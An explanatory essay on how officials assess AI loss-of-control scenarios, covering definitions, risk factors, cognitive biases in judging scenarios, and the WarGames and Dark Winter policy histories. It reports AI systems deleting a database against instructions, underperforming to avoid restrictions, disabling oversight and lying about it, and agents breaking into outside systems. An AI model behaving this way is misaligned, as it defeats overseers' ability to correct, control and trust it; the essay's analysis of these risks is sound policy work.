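# How policymakers and security analysts judge AI loss-of-control scenarios

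## What a loss-of-control scenario is and who has to judge it

A loss-of-control scenario describes how one or more AI systems might come to operate outside anyone's control, with control extremely difficult or impossible to regain. These scenarios range from a software agent blacking out part of a power grid to human extinction. The worry is about as old as computing (Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced it), and governments discussed it together in November 2023 at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to a discussion paper for the summit, which Rappler covered in *AI seeking to ‘reduce human control’ among risks tackled*, some researchers doubted that anyone could assess how plausible such futures were, while others thought they were the default result of the way AI was being developed.

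Officials have had to work with both views ever since. Legislators, ministers' advisers, defence analysts and emergency planners must each decide what to do about an event that nobody can stage as an experiment. They must also decide which event they mean, because definitions differ considerably.

### Definitions, and the question of recovery

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a synthesis by 96 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defined loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) changed the last clause to require that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". The new definition includes systems that people could rein in only after a ruinous effort, whereas the older wording left it unclear whether such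 systems counted.

Other official definitions leave out recovery. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares several official definitions and applies this one to a real incident. A coding system wiped a company's production database after users had told it to change nothing. The users could not reliably direct the system, so the European wording arguably covers the case. The 2025 safety report's wording does not, because people regained control easily.

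A United States bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control even more broadly. It lists seven behaviours, any one of which qualifies, and the first is behaving contrary to the instructions of designers or operators. Read literally, this covers minor errors, such as a chatbot answering in English after a user has asked for French.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, also chose the weaker sense. Its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (21 September 2026), defines loss of control to cover any case where people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. Bengio co-chairs the panel, so he presided over both this loose definition and the strict one from February.

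| Definition | What has to happen | Must recovery be hard? |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, January 2025 | Systems operate outside anyone's control | Yes, with no clear path back |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Systems operate outside anyone's control | Yes, extremely costly or impossible |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Any of seven behaviours, such as acting against instructions | No |
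| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, September 2026 | Humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system | No |

Some public arguments that look like disputes about facts come from differences in this last column. In August 2026 John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu that the scenario in which humans can no longer control AI had not happened (*As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*). In November Stuart Russell of Berkeley said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). Russell was referring to AI agents (systems that plan and act over many steps with little supervision) that had temporarily taken over part of their developer's computing infrastructure. Thickstun meant something people could not undo, so both can be right. The phrase "loss of control"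 is best kept for Thickstun's stricter sense, with a warning wherever somebody uses the weaker one.

A loss-of-control scenario differs from misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm and someone, possibly an enemy, is in control. The distinction is less clear in a case Bengio discussed in 2025, in which a person could deliberately instruct a capable system to resist all later interference, including that person's own. It also differs from "passive" loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to systems too fast or opaque to supervise, or stop checking them. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 chapter to "active" loss of control, in which a system's behaviour undermines human control. Most of the scenarios that reach security officials are of this kind.

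Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most of the literature on the subject never says what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that view, control comes in degrees and belongs to a particular person or institution, so a ministry may lose control of its payments system while the government keeps control of the country. Loss of control in this broad sense long predates advanced AI, as they acknowledge, so identifying a case of it is a poor warning of danger. But the definition is useful to officials because it requires them to ask who would lose control of what.

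### Degrees of severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues responded to the confusion by grading the outcomes. They searched 130 works for passages that either described in detail the events leading to an outcome or argued closely for how an AI system could cause it. Forty of these passages met at least one of four governance definitions. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for the team to estimate its economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involved war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

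The team placed each scenario on two scales. Severity measures how many people the event harms and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt, both by stopping the system from doing more and by halting the damage already under way. From this came three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, is fairly easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion. US homeland-security planners in 2011 treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event from $1 billion in losses; the higher figure adjusts for inflation.
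- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be, as with human extinction.

The three degrees are useful in conversation, but the graph behind them is weaker than it looks. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence, so every scenario falls on the diagonal. They concede that the proxy is imperfect. Computer viruses, an example from Bengio's 2025 report, have long spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly, yet the internet has not collapsed. They are highly persistent but only moderately severe, and the graph cannot represent that combination.

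There are also no scenarios at the low end of the scale. The least costly of the 12 cost about $30 billion, about twenty times the threshold for a national-level event. An official looking for guidance on small early failures will find few worked examples in this literature.

### The links in the chain, and which of them officials can check

Bengio and colleagues named three factors that must be present together: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. The strict definition implies a fourth, that people fail to recover. If each factor had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen.

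**Capability.** The 2026 safety report lists seven relevant abilities, including long-range planning, deception, evading oversight and copying oneself to new machines. Experts disagree on which combination would be enough. Officials can read test results, but most of those results come from tests run by others. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited validation by independent evaluators. The UN panel similarly concluded in its preliminary report of July 2026 that most countries "lack the technical expertise" to assess the most capable models, according to passages The Citizen quoted in *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. Britain, whose AI Security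 Institute runs its own evaluations, is one of the exceptions.

Models increasingly recognise tests, which is a problem even for a well-equipped institute. Bengio and colleagues reproduced reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 model that refer to a possible test, and cited experiments in which models scored lower than usual after learning that a high score would restrict their deployment. A reassuring result may therefore understate what a system can do.

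**Propensity** is the hardest link for an outsider to inspect. A system may be "misaligned", meaning it tends to behave in ways that conflict with its developers' or users' intentions. Misalignment can arise by accident. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The theoretical argument for expecting worse is that an overseer can interfere with almost any goal, so a system that pursues its goal capably enough has a reason to avoid oversight. Russell's example is a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if someone has switched it off. Bengio set out this argument in 2025, along with its main weakness. Some key mathematical models behind it assume that all the ways a system might generalise from its training are equally likely, which is false, and they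 rely on the notion of a system's "goals", which nobody can yet observe directly. There is also laboratory evidence from models that disabled simulated oversight, and then made false statements about it, after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". It is debatable how closely such an instruction resembles ordinary use, and a civil servant has no independent way to settle the question.

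**Environment.** Officials have real influence over the environment an AI system operates in. Bengio and colleagues divide it into criticality (how important the connected systems are), access (the channels through which the AI system can act) and permissions (what it may do without asking). A government can list the agents its own departments run and the credentials each one holds. A regulator can ask a grid operator or a bank for the same information. Stix and colleagues built their advice around the environment because understanding of capabilities and propensities is still poor, while anyone can apply the old security rule of granting the fewest permissions a task needs. But outsiders see little of what happens on the developer's own premises, where the most capable systems run before release.

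Officials can rehearse recovery to find out whether a shutdown order reaches every process, how long it takes, and whether staff can carry on by hand. But a rehearsal cannot reproduce a system that has prepared for the shutdown. Somani and colleagues warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

The fourth link also helps interpret the September brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. When the brief was published, Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together that summer, when agents under evaluation at the AI company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. Those are the first three links, and people then stopped the activity. In its summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment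 and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel added that stopping these agents does not demonstrate that humans will keep control of more capable ones. The panel did not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control.

### How the safety reports described expert disagreement

In January 2025 Bengio reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because of its severity. He reported that experts agreed that the AI systems of the time could not undermine human control. The necessary capabilities were unlikely to arrive in the next several years unless progress turned out to be extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule out their arrival.

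In the key findings of the February 2026 edition, some experts find the scenarios implausible, and others find them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention due to their high potential severity". The findings no longer list a separate group who simply think loss of control is likely. The quoted view concerns preparation as much as probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 60 per cent could both hold it. Bengio and colleagues traced the disagreement to different expectations about capabilities, propensities and deployment. The sceptics they cite argue that AI systems will never acquire the needed abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

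That edition came out some months before the agent incidents of summer 2026, so readers should now check some of its judgements against them. Bengio and colleagues wrote that systems showed only early signs of the relevant capabilities, in rudimentary form in laboratories, and could not yet use several of them together in real-world environments. They also reported that the length of task an agent can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By July the UN panel put the doubling time at four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

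### Possible, plausible, probable, credible

Much of the confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish four different judgements. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an October 2026 opinion article in Eurasia Review, gives an example that helps to separate them. A military logistics officer suspends an AI system's authority to redirect shipments because its data have proved unreliable. The main interface confirms the order, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service.

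This scenario is possible because it contradicts neither logic nor physics. It is plausible because the order reached one service and missed the other, a known type of failure in ordinary software. Its probability is the chance that it happens in a given period, such as one in 500 per year of operation. That figure is invented, because nobody has the operating record needed to estimate a real one. The scenario is credible if the commander considers it worth attention or preparation, such as a day spent rehearsing it.

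How likely a scenario is doesn't settle whether it justifies preparation, because the stakes matter too. A one-in-500 chance may well justify a day's rehearsal if the shipments are ammunition, while a one-in-five chance may justify no preparation if they are office chairs. An official who responds to a request for preparation by saying "that's very unlikely" therefore hasn't answered it yet. Nor has an advocate shown that the event is likely by showing that a mechanism for it works.

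### Who judges, and by what standard

Legislators need a definition of loss of control that a court or regulator can apply. If the definition covers every chatbot that fails to follow an instruction, it will produce many reports of trivial incidents. Stix and colleagues worry that this kind of "crying wolf" could lead officials to regard the whole subject as speculative. But regulators could do little with a definition that applies only once control cannot be recovered.

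Ministers and their staff weigh a measure's immediate drawbacks against harm that may never come. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave a society exposed. For example, keeping AI out of critical infrastructure gives up any benefits it would have brought, but letting it in means trusting safeguards that nobody has tested against a much more capable system. A minister can reasonably act on an unlikely scenario, but will want to know the action's drawbacks and whether it can be undone.

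Intelligence analysts have to state separately how likely something is and how sure they are. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 ties words such as "likely" to percentage ranges. Severe loss of control is hard to assess this way because there are no past cases from which to take a base rate. Defence analysts often have a narrower question about a particular system in a particular operation. The Eurasia Review article proposes that they judge control to have failed for that operation if accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires. This test does not require proof that the machine intended anything.

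Emergency planners start from consequences, so they can prepare for a blackout of a given size without settling what might cause it. The 2011 homeland-security assessment that Stix and colleagues borrowed from set $100 million in direct losses as the threshold for treating an earthquake, flood or hurricane as a national-level event. For AI, Somani and colleagues found no common framework for analysing loss-of-control risks and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended a shared definition, agreed criteria for detection and regular training exercises.

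### Three ways of putting a scenario to officials

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion of a hypothetical crisis. Participants take assigned roles, often close to their real jobs, and a facilitator describes events in stages that the designers have planned beforehand. For example, the participants might first hear about an odd failure in a hospital network, then a second one abroad, then a message from an AI company's lawyers. At each stage, they say what they would do and who would have the authority to do it. The exercise can expose a missing phone number or a gap in the law, but it doesn't test whether the crisis could occur, because the participants assume that it has.

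In a wargame, the players' decisions change what happens next, usually against opponents who are trying to win. If one team cuts off a data centre, the other may move its operations elsewhere, and an umpire or a set of rules determines the result. Wargames are good at revealing moves that no single planner would have thought of, but their results depend heavily on the rules. For example, players will find containment difficult if the designers decide that an AI system can copy itself in a day.

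Written scenarios describe a sequence of future events. They range from a page to the length of a short book, and many do not include probabilities. A scenario may have several branches or follow a single line of events in detail, month by month. Bengio and colleagues offered several branches for AI progress to 2030, calling it plausible that progress would slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. Unlike the player of a game, the reader of a written scenario can stop at any step and ask whether it follows from the one before. But the author has chosen every step, so the scenario cannot include a move that the author did not think of.

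## Experiments on how a detailed story changes judged probability

Readers can check a written scenario step by step, but they often judge it as a whole. Psychologists have found that a well-chosen detail then tends to make the story more convincing, even though it is one more thing that has to come true. Most of these experiments used students, but the two closest to the work of security analysts used professionals. One tested forecasters in 1982, and the other was a set of scenario exercises that the political psychologist Philip Tetlock ran with experts on world politics.

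### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their own work. One group estimated how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. The other estimated how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations completely, both in 1983. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more.

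*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reported average estimates of 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the break together. (These are geometric means, which give less weight to a few very high answers.) The forecasters thought the combination more than three times as likely as the break alone. But the combination can't be more likely, because every future that contains both events also contains the break. Judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

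The forecasters showed the same effect, but more weakly, when they considered a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption. Their average estimate was 0.22 per cent for the fall alone and 0.36 per cent for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Among 245 students at the University of British Columbia, the average estimate was 2.2 per cent for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1 per cent for a flood of that size following an earthquake in California.

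No forecaster answered both versions of a question, so none contradicted themselves, and their estimates may have been reasonable. Someone asked only about diplomatic relations may not have thought of Poland, and someone reminded of Poland could reasonably raise their estimate. If so, the shorter question led to estimates that were too low, and the longer one improved them. The experiment can't rule this out, because it shows that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent but not which was closer to the truth. Tversky and Kahneman preferred the explanation that people naturally ask how likely a break would be if the Soviet Union had invaded, and that their high answer raises their estimate of the chance that both events happen.

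Either way, an official who compares a risk described in one sentence with one described over several pages is not making a fair comparison. The story raised the estimated probability, but even the higher estimate was below one in 200, so people still considered an invasion very unlikely.

### Why causes and motives are persuasive

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, participants read a personality sketch of a fictional woman called Linda that suggested she was a feminist. Many then judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller, because the added detail fitted the sketch. When participants were told only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost all of them ranked the options correctly.

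A causal link, like a personality sketch, can lead people to judge two things together more probable than one of them alone. In one problem, 115 students considered a man picked at random from a health survey. Asked which was more probable, 58 per cent chose "he has had a heart attack and is over 55" over "he has had a heart attack". When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, which removed the causal link, the error rate fell to 29 per cent.

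Motives are the kind of detail that matters most in stories about AI. In one experiment, 171 students read about a secretive businessman who had been convicted of smuggling and was under police investigation, then ranked how likely the police were to reach various conclusions. One conclusion was that he had killed an employee, and half of the students saw a version that added a motive, to stop the employee from talking to the police. The killing was ranked as more likely than drug addiction by 23 per cent of the students who saw no motive and 50 per cent of those who saw one. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive tends to make an act seem more probable if it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind unprompted.

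By extension, a reader who is new to the subject may find "the system disabled its monitoring so that nobody could switch it off" more believable than "the system disabled its monitoring". But the shorter sentence must be at least as probable, because it also covers software faults, operator mistakes and every other motive.

Some psychologists think these errors are mostly a matter of language, because people may reasonably take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman had tested one version of this objection with a bet that never mentioned probability. Students picked a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was identical to another except for an extra green at the start, so it could never be the better bet. But it looked more typical of a mostly green die, and 65 per cent of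 the students playing for real money chose it. Expertise also gave little protection against conjunction errors. When the researchers showed 24 physicians that they had made such errors in a questionnaire, the physicians did not defend their answers, and most seemed dismayed at having made such an elementary mistake.

Simple changes to the question made the error much less common. In another version of the heart-attack problem, 65 per cent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. The error rate fell to 31 per cent when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25 per cent when the question asked about 100 men instead of percentages. With both changes, it was 11 per cent. Asking about 100 cases is hard to apply to loss of control, since nobody has 100 comparable cases to imagine, but an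 analyst can ask for an estimate of each part before asking about the whole.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of taking AI risk seriously, applied the same lesson to stories about the future in his essay *Burdensome Details*. He argued that when a story says China will do something, for example, readers should ask how the author knows it will be China. Readers could ask this about many details in AI 2027, a published month-by-month forecast that reached officials.

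### Imagining an event

Imagining an event may make it seem more likely even without a causal story. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment run before the 1976 American presidential election, in which 97 undergraduates were asked to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Having some students also explain the result they had imagined made no difference. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

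In his second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had previously been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game. Predictions of the team's win-loss record showed no effect, so imagining an event evidently doesn't shift every judgement related to it.

Later experiments extended the finding to events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think the event was more likely to happen to them, and imagining it repeatedly strengthened the effect.

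Steven Sherman and colleagues found an exception in 1985. They told students about an illness supposedly spreading on campus, with symptoms that were either easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, or hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined having the easy ones thought they were more likely to catch the illness, while those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it. The students seem to have treated the difficulty of picturing the illness as evidence that they wouldn't catch it.

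Loss-of-control scenarios differ in how easy they are to imagine. Most people can picture a city without electricity, but a system that gradually makes its overseers' reports less accurate is much harder to picture. If Sherman's result carries over, asking a minister to imagine the second scenario could make it seem less likely, regardless of how likely it is. This extrapolates from students and a fictitious illness, but anyone who writes briefings could test it.

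Imagining consequences can also correct people's estimates when they have facts to go with it. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes experiments, published in 2021, in which this combination improved people's perception of pandemic risk. People can compare their guesses about a pandemic with case counts and infection rates, but they have no such data for loss of control.

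### When the possibilities add up to more than 100 per cent

Officials often see lists of possible failures instead of a single story. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler dealt with lists in *Support Theory* (1994), which starts from the idea that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can produce different numbers. In the theory, a person has some amount of support, s, for each description, and judges the probability of hypothesis H over alternative A as:

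P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "the safeguards fail" has a support of 2 and "the safeguards hold" has a support of 6. The judged probability of failure is then 2/8, or 25 per cent. If the briefing instead says "the safeguards fail because of stolen credentials, a faulty update, an overlooked server or anything else", the event is the same, but the list brings more ways of failing to mind. If this raises the support for failure to 4, the judged probability becomes 4/10, or 40 per cent. Tversky and Koehler called this "unpacking". Listing the ways the safeguards could hold would likewise lower the estimate of failure.

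The theory also predicts that judged probabilities will add up to 100 per cent when there are two possibilities, but to more than that when people judge three or more separately. The excess might arise because people take an item's presence on a list as a hint that it matters. To test this, the researchers asked each person to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of that person's telephone number. The digit gave no hint about family size, yet the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

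Unpacking a category into examples does not always raise its judged probability. Steven Sloman and colleagues tested unpacking again in 2004, in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, and found that it either had no effect or lowered the estimate. The less typical the examples, the more they tended to lower it. A briefing that illustrates loss of control with its most unusual forms could therefore make loss of control seem less likely than a briefing with no examples would.

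Unpacking a question into detailed scenarios can make experts' probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported nearly 20 years of predictions by specialists, who typically had doctorates and had worked in their fields for an average of 12 years. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes were generally better forecasters, but they did badly in a scenario exercise about whether Canada would break up, which Jason Collins recounts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts first answered the simple question, and their probabilities added up to 100 per cent. They then assigned probabilities to many detailed combinations of election results, referendum outcomes, economic downturns and degrees of hostility.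 These added up to 158 per cent on average, and to 209 per cent among the foxes.

A similar exercise dealt with the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing about the book on Econlib (2006), stressed that foxes who specialised in the topic were the worst affected, since they could presumably think of the most ways each outcome could come about. The exercise also led participants to raise their estimates for events that did not happen. Canada is an imperfect example of this, because Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995, and an expert who had thought a break-up fairly likely was not obviously foolish. But the total of 158 per cent would have been a mistake whatever happened to Canada.

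Having experts adjust their estimates afterwards to total 100 per cent did not solve the problem. Collins notes that the foxes tended not to return to their original answers, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. This suggests that an agency should write down its experts' estimates before a scenario exercise and keep them. The experts can still notice something they had missed during the exercise, but they should be able to name it if they want to change their estimates.

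In three field experiments with practising experts, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found results on the use of multiple scenarios that were contrary to past findings (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*). But the experts were judging investments, and people can change their minds about an investment without changing how likely they think any future is. Whether games shift estimates as Tetlock's written branches did is a separate question.

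### The arithmetic of one story and of many

Suppose a loss-of-control story has five necessary steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The story feels likely at each point because every step is more likely than not. But the chance that all five happen is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so a reader who agrees that each step is likely should still expect the story not to come true.

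Now suppose there are ten different routes to the same outcome, each with a 2 per cent chance. An official could look at each in turn, correctly decide that it is very unlikely, and dismiss it. But if the routes are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.98 to the power of ten, or about 82 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 18 per cent that at least one does. That is almost the same as the chance of the single story that seemed likely.

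Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probability by scenarios makes an outcome that needs a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. They thought scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible or help set bounds on its probability, but could be highly misleading as the main way of estimating that probability.

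Both calculations depend on how the events are related. The 17 per cent is correct if each 70 per cent takes the earlier steps into account. But people often judge each step by itself, and multiplying those estimates is valid only if the steps are independent. Suppose there is an even chance that safeguards are weak everywhere, and each step has a 95 per cent chance if they are weak and a 45 per cent chance if they are strong. Each step still has a 70 per cent chance on average, but the chance of all five is about 40 per cent, because if the first step happens, safeguards are probably weak, which makes the later steps more likely.

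A shared condition has the opposite effect on the ten routes, lowering the chance that at least one happens. Suppose every route requires a capability that AI systems have a 10 per cent chance of acquiring, and that if they acquire it, each route has an independent 20 per cent chance. Each route still has a 2 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one happens is only about 9 per cent, half the earlier figure. For an analyst who knows only the separate estimates, the chance that all five steps happen could be anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the ten routes happens could be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent.

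An analyst can raise or lower the final probability, even unintentionally, by choosing how finely to divide the story. If each of the five original steps is split in two, the estimates for the smaller steps should rise. A reader who keeps using 70 per cent for all ten will get less than 3 per cent, and repeating this mistake with more steps will make almost any event look impossible. Similarly, one route described in three slightly different ways should not count three times. Sceptics who multiply many steps and advocates who add up many routes should both explain where one step or route ends and the next begins.

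### Dismissing an event because it is unfamiliar or sounds like a film

Detail can make people overrate a story's probability, but they can also reject a story because of what it reminds them of, or because it reminds them of nothing. If people judge likelihood by what comes easily to mind, they will tend to underrate an event that has never happened. A lack of precedent is some evidence that an event is rare, but it is weak evidence when the record is short. An event with a 26 per cent chance of happening each year would still have about a one in twenty chance of not happening in ten years. Ten years without an event therefore cannot rule out even a fairly high annual risk, and they are weaker evidence still if the technology has changed a great deal over that period.

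Expertise can make this kind of dismissal easier. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that professional observers of world politics who were strongly committed to a general theory and preferred settled explanations were more likely to deny that events they had already explained could easily have turned out differently. The study covered judgements about the past, but similar experts may be just as quick to reject a future that doesn't fit their theory. This habit is not always harmful. In the Canadian exercise, hedgehogs who scoffed at odd possibilities avoided the foxes' mistake, and most of the odd possibilities on any long list will never happen.

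Films make an event easy to picture but also mark it as invented. Carroll's results suggest that having seen an AI system turn on its makers in a film should make such an event seem more likely. But an official may just as easily dismiss the event as a film plot. The experiments on elections and illnesses cannot show which effect is stronger. A scenario's resemblance to a film is very little evidence for or against it, because screenwriters choose events for their drama, whether or not they could actually happen.

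One remedy is to describe the event without its dramatic parts. An official who reads "The AI escapes" is likely to think of a film, but one who reads "A program with valid credentials copied itself to a second server before anyone revoked them" is more likely to ask about credentials and servers. The plainer description also leaves out the motive, one of the details that most inflate people's probability estimates.

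A related worry is that dramatic stories about AI draw attention away from harms it is already causing, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. But the participants were members of the public, who could say they were worried without giving anything up. A ministry with ten analysts has to take one off another subject to study loss of control, so it could still have less time for immediate harms even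 if its staff remain just as concerned about them.

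## Two earlier scenarios that moved US policy: the film WarGames and the smallpox exercise Dark Winter

Policymakers do not always dismiss a scenario because it sounds like a film. On 4 June 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a military computer, mistakes its war-planning program for a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. Fifteen months later, he signed the first presidential directive on computer security. In June 2001, former officials spent two days acting out a smallpox attack on the United States in an exercise called Dark Winter. Within two years, the government had a plan to vaccinate up to 10.5 million people. In both cases, the order of events is much clearer than how much the film or exercise influenced the policy.

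### The president's question and the answer

The Reagan Library's list of films the Reagans watched confirms the date of the screening and that it took place at Camp David. Most of what is known about the following days comes from the journalist Kaplan (2016), whose *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* draws on interviews with participants and documents from the same library. On 8 June Reagan met his national-security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. He put down his index cards and recounted the film's plot, while some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

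Vessey could answer quickly because specialists had been asking the same question for years. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, the question went to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and concluded that other countries could one day do the same to American ones.

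The film owed a good deal to Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had warned in April 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and then move around it at will. When the screenwriters consulted him in 1980, they doubted that an outsider could telephone a computer at NORAD, the command responsible for North American air defence. Ware told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. He was also an old friend of Latham's. The film and the official answer therefore both drew partly on Ware's knowledge, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it first appears. The NSA's success at breaking into foreign systems was better evidence, and it did not depend on the film.

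### The paper trail behind NSDD-145

Reagan signed the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), usually known as NSDD-145, on 17 September 1984. A CIA routing sheet dated 7 September 1983, filed with the White House's draft *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), describes part of the drafting. According to the sheet, a National Security Council staff member had convened a small working group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, about twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. A CIA official noted on the sheet that adding computers greatly changed the policy's scope and that the NSA's proposed role was controversial.

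Neither the routing sheet nor the draft mentions *WarGames*. The dates fit Kaplan's account, in which the president's question set off a series of memos and studies that led to the directive. They also fit another explanation, that officials were updating a six-year-old policy because computers and telephone networks were merging. The directive opens with that point. The film may have started the work, sped it up, or given people like Latham a chance to do what they already wanted. A memo linking the working group to the president's question would help settle the matter.

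A House subcommittee also published a report on computer security in April 1984, five months before Reagan signed the directive. GAO, the congressional audit office, cited the report in 1985 testimony on the directive. The film may have influenced Congress more directly than the directive. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* that committees considering anti-hacking bills watched clips from the film. Those bills led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

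Many later retellings add little independent evidence. For example, New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* relies on Kaplan for the White House meeting. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, is a more useful source because he was at the screening. He told MEL Magazine that Nancy Reagan broke the silence afterwards by asking whether it could really happen. In The Washington Times (2018), however, he wrote that the film had weighed on Reagan as a warning about accidental nuclear war and reinforced views Reagan already held. That article does not mention computer security.

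The two accounts are compatible because the film tells two stories: an outsider gets into a military computer, and a computer in charge of the nuclear arsenal nearly starts a war that nobody wants. Reagan's "something like this" could have meant either, but the policy that followed dealt with intruders. The second story is closer to loss of control, and confirming that outsiders could break in gave no further reason to think a computer would launch missiles. The general who ran NORAD had told the screenwriters that he slept well because he, a human, was in charge, but he also complained that the Defense Department was pressing to take people out of the process.

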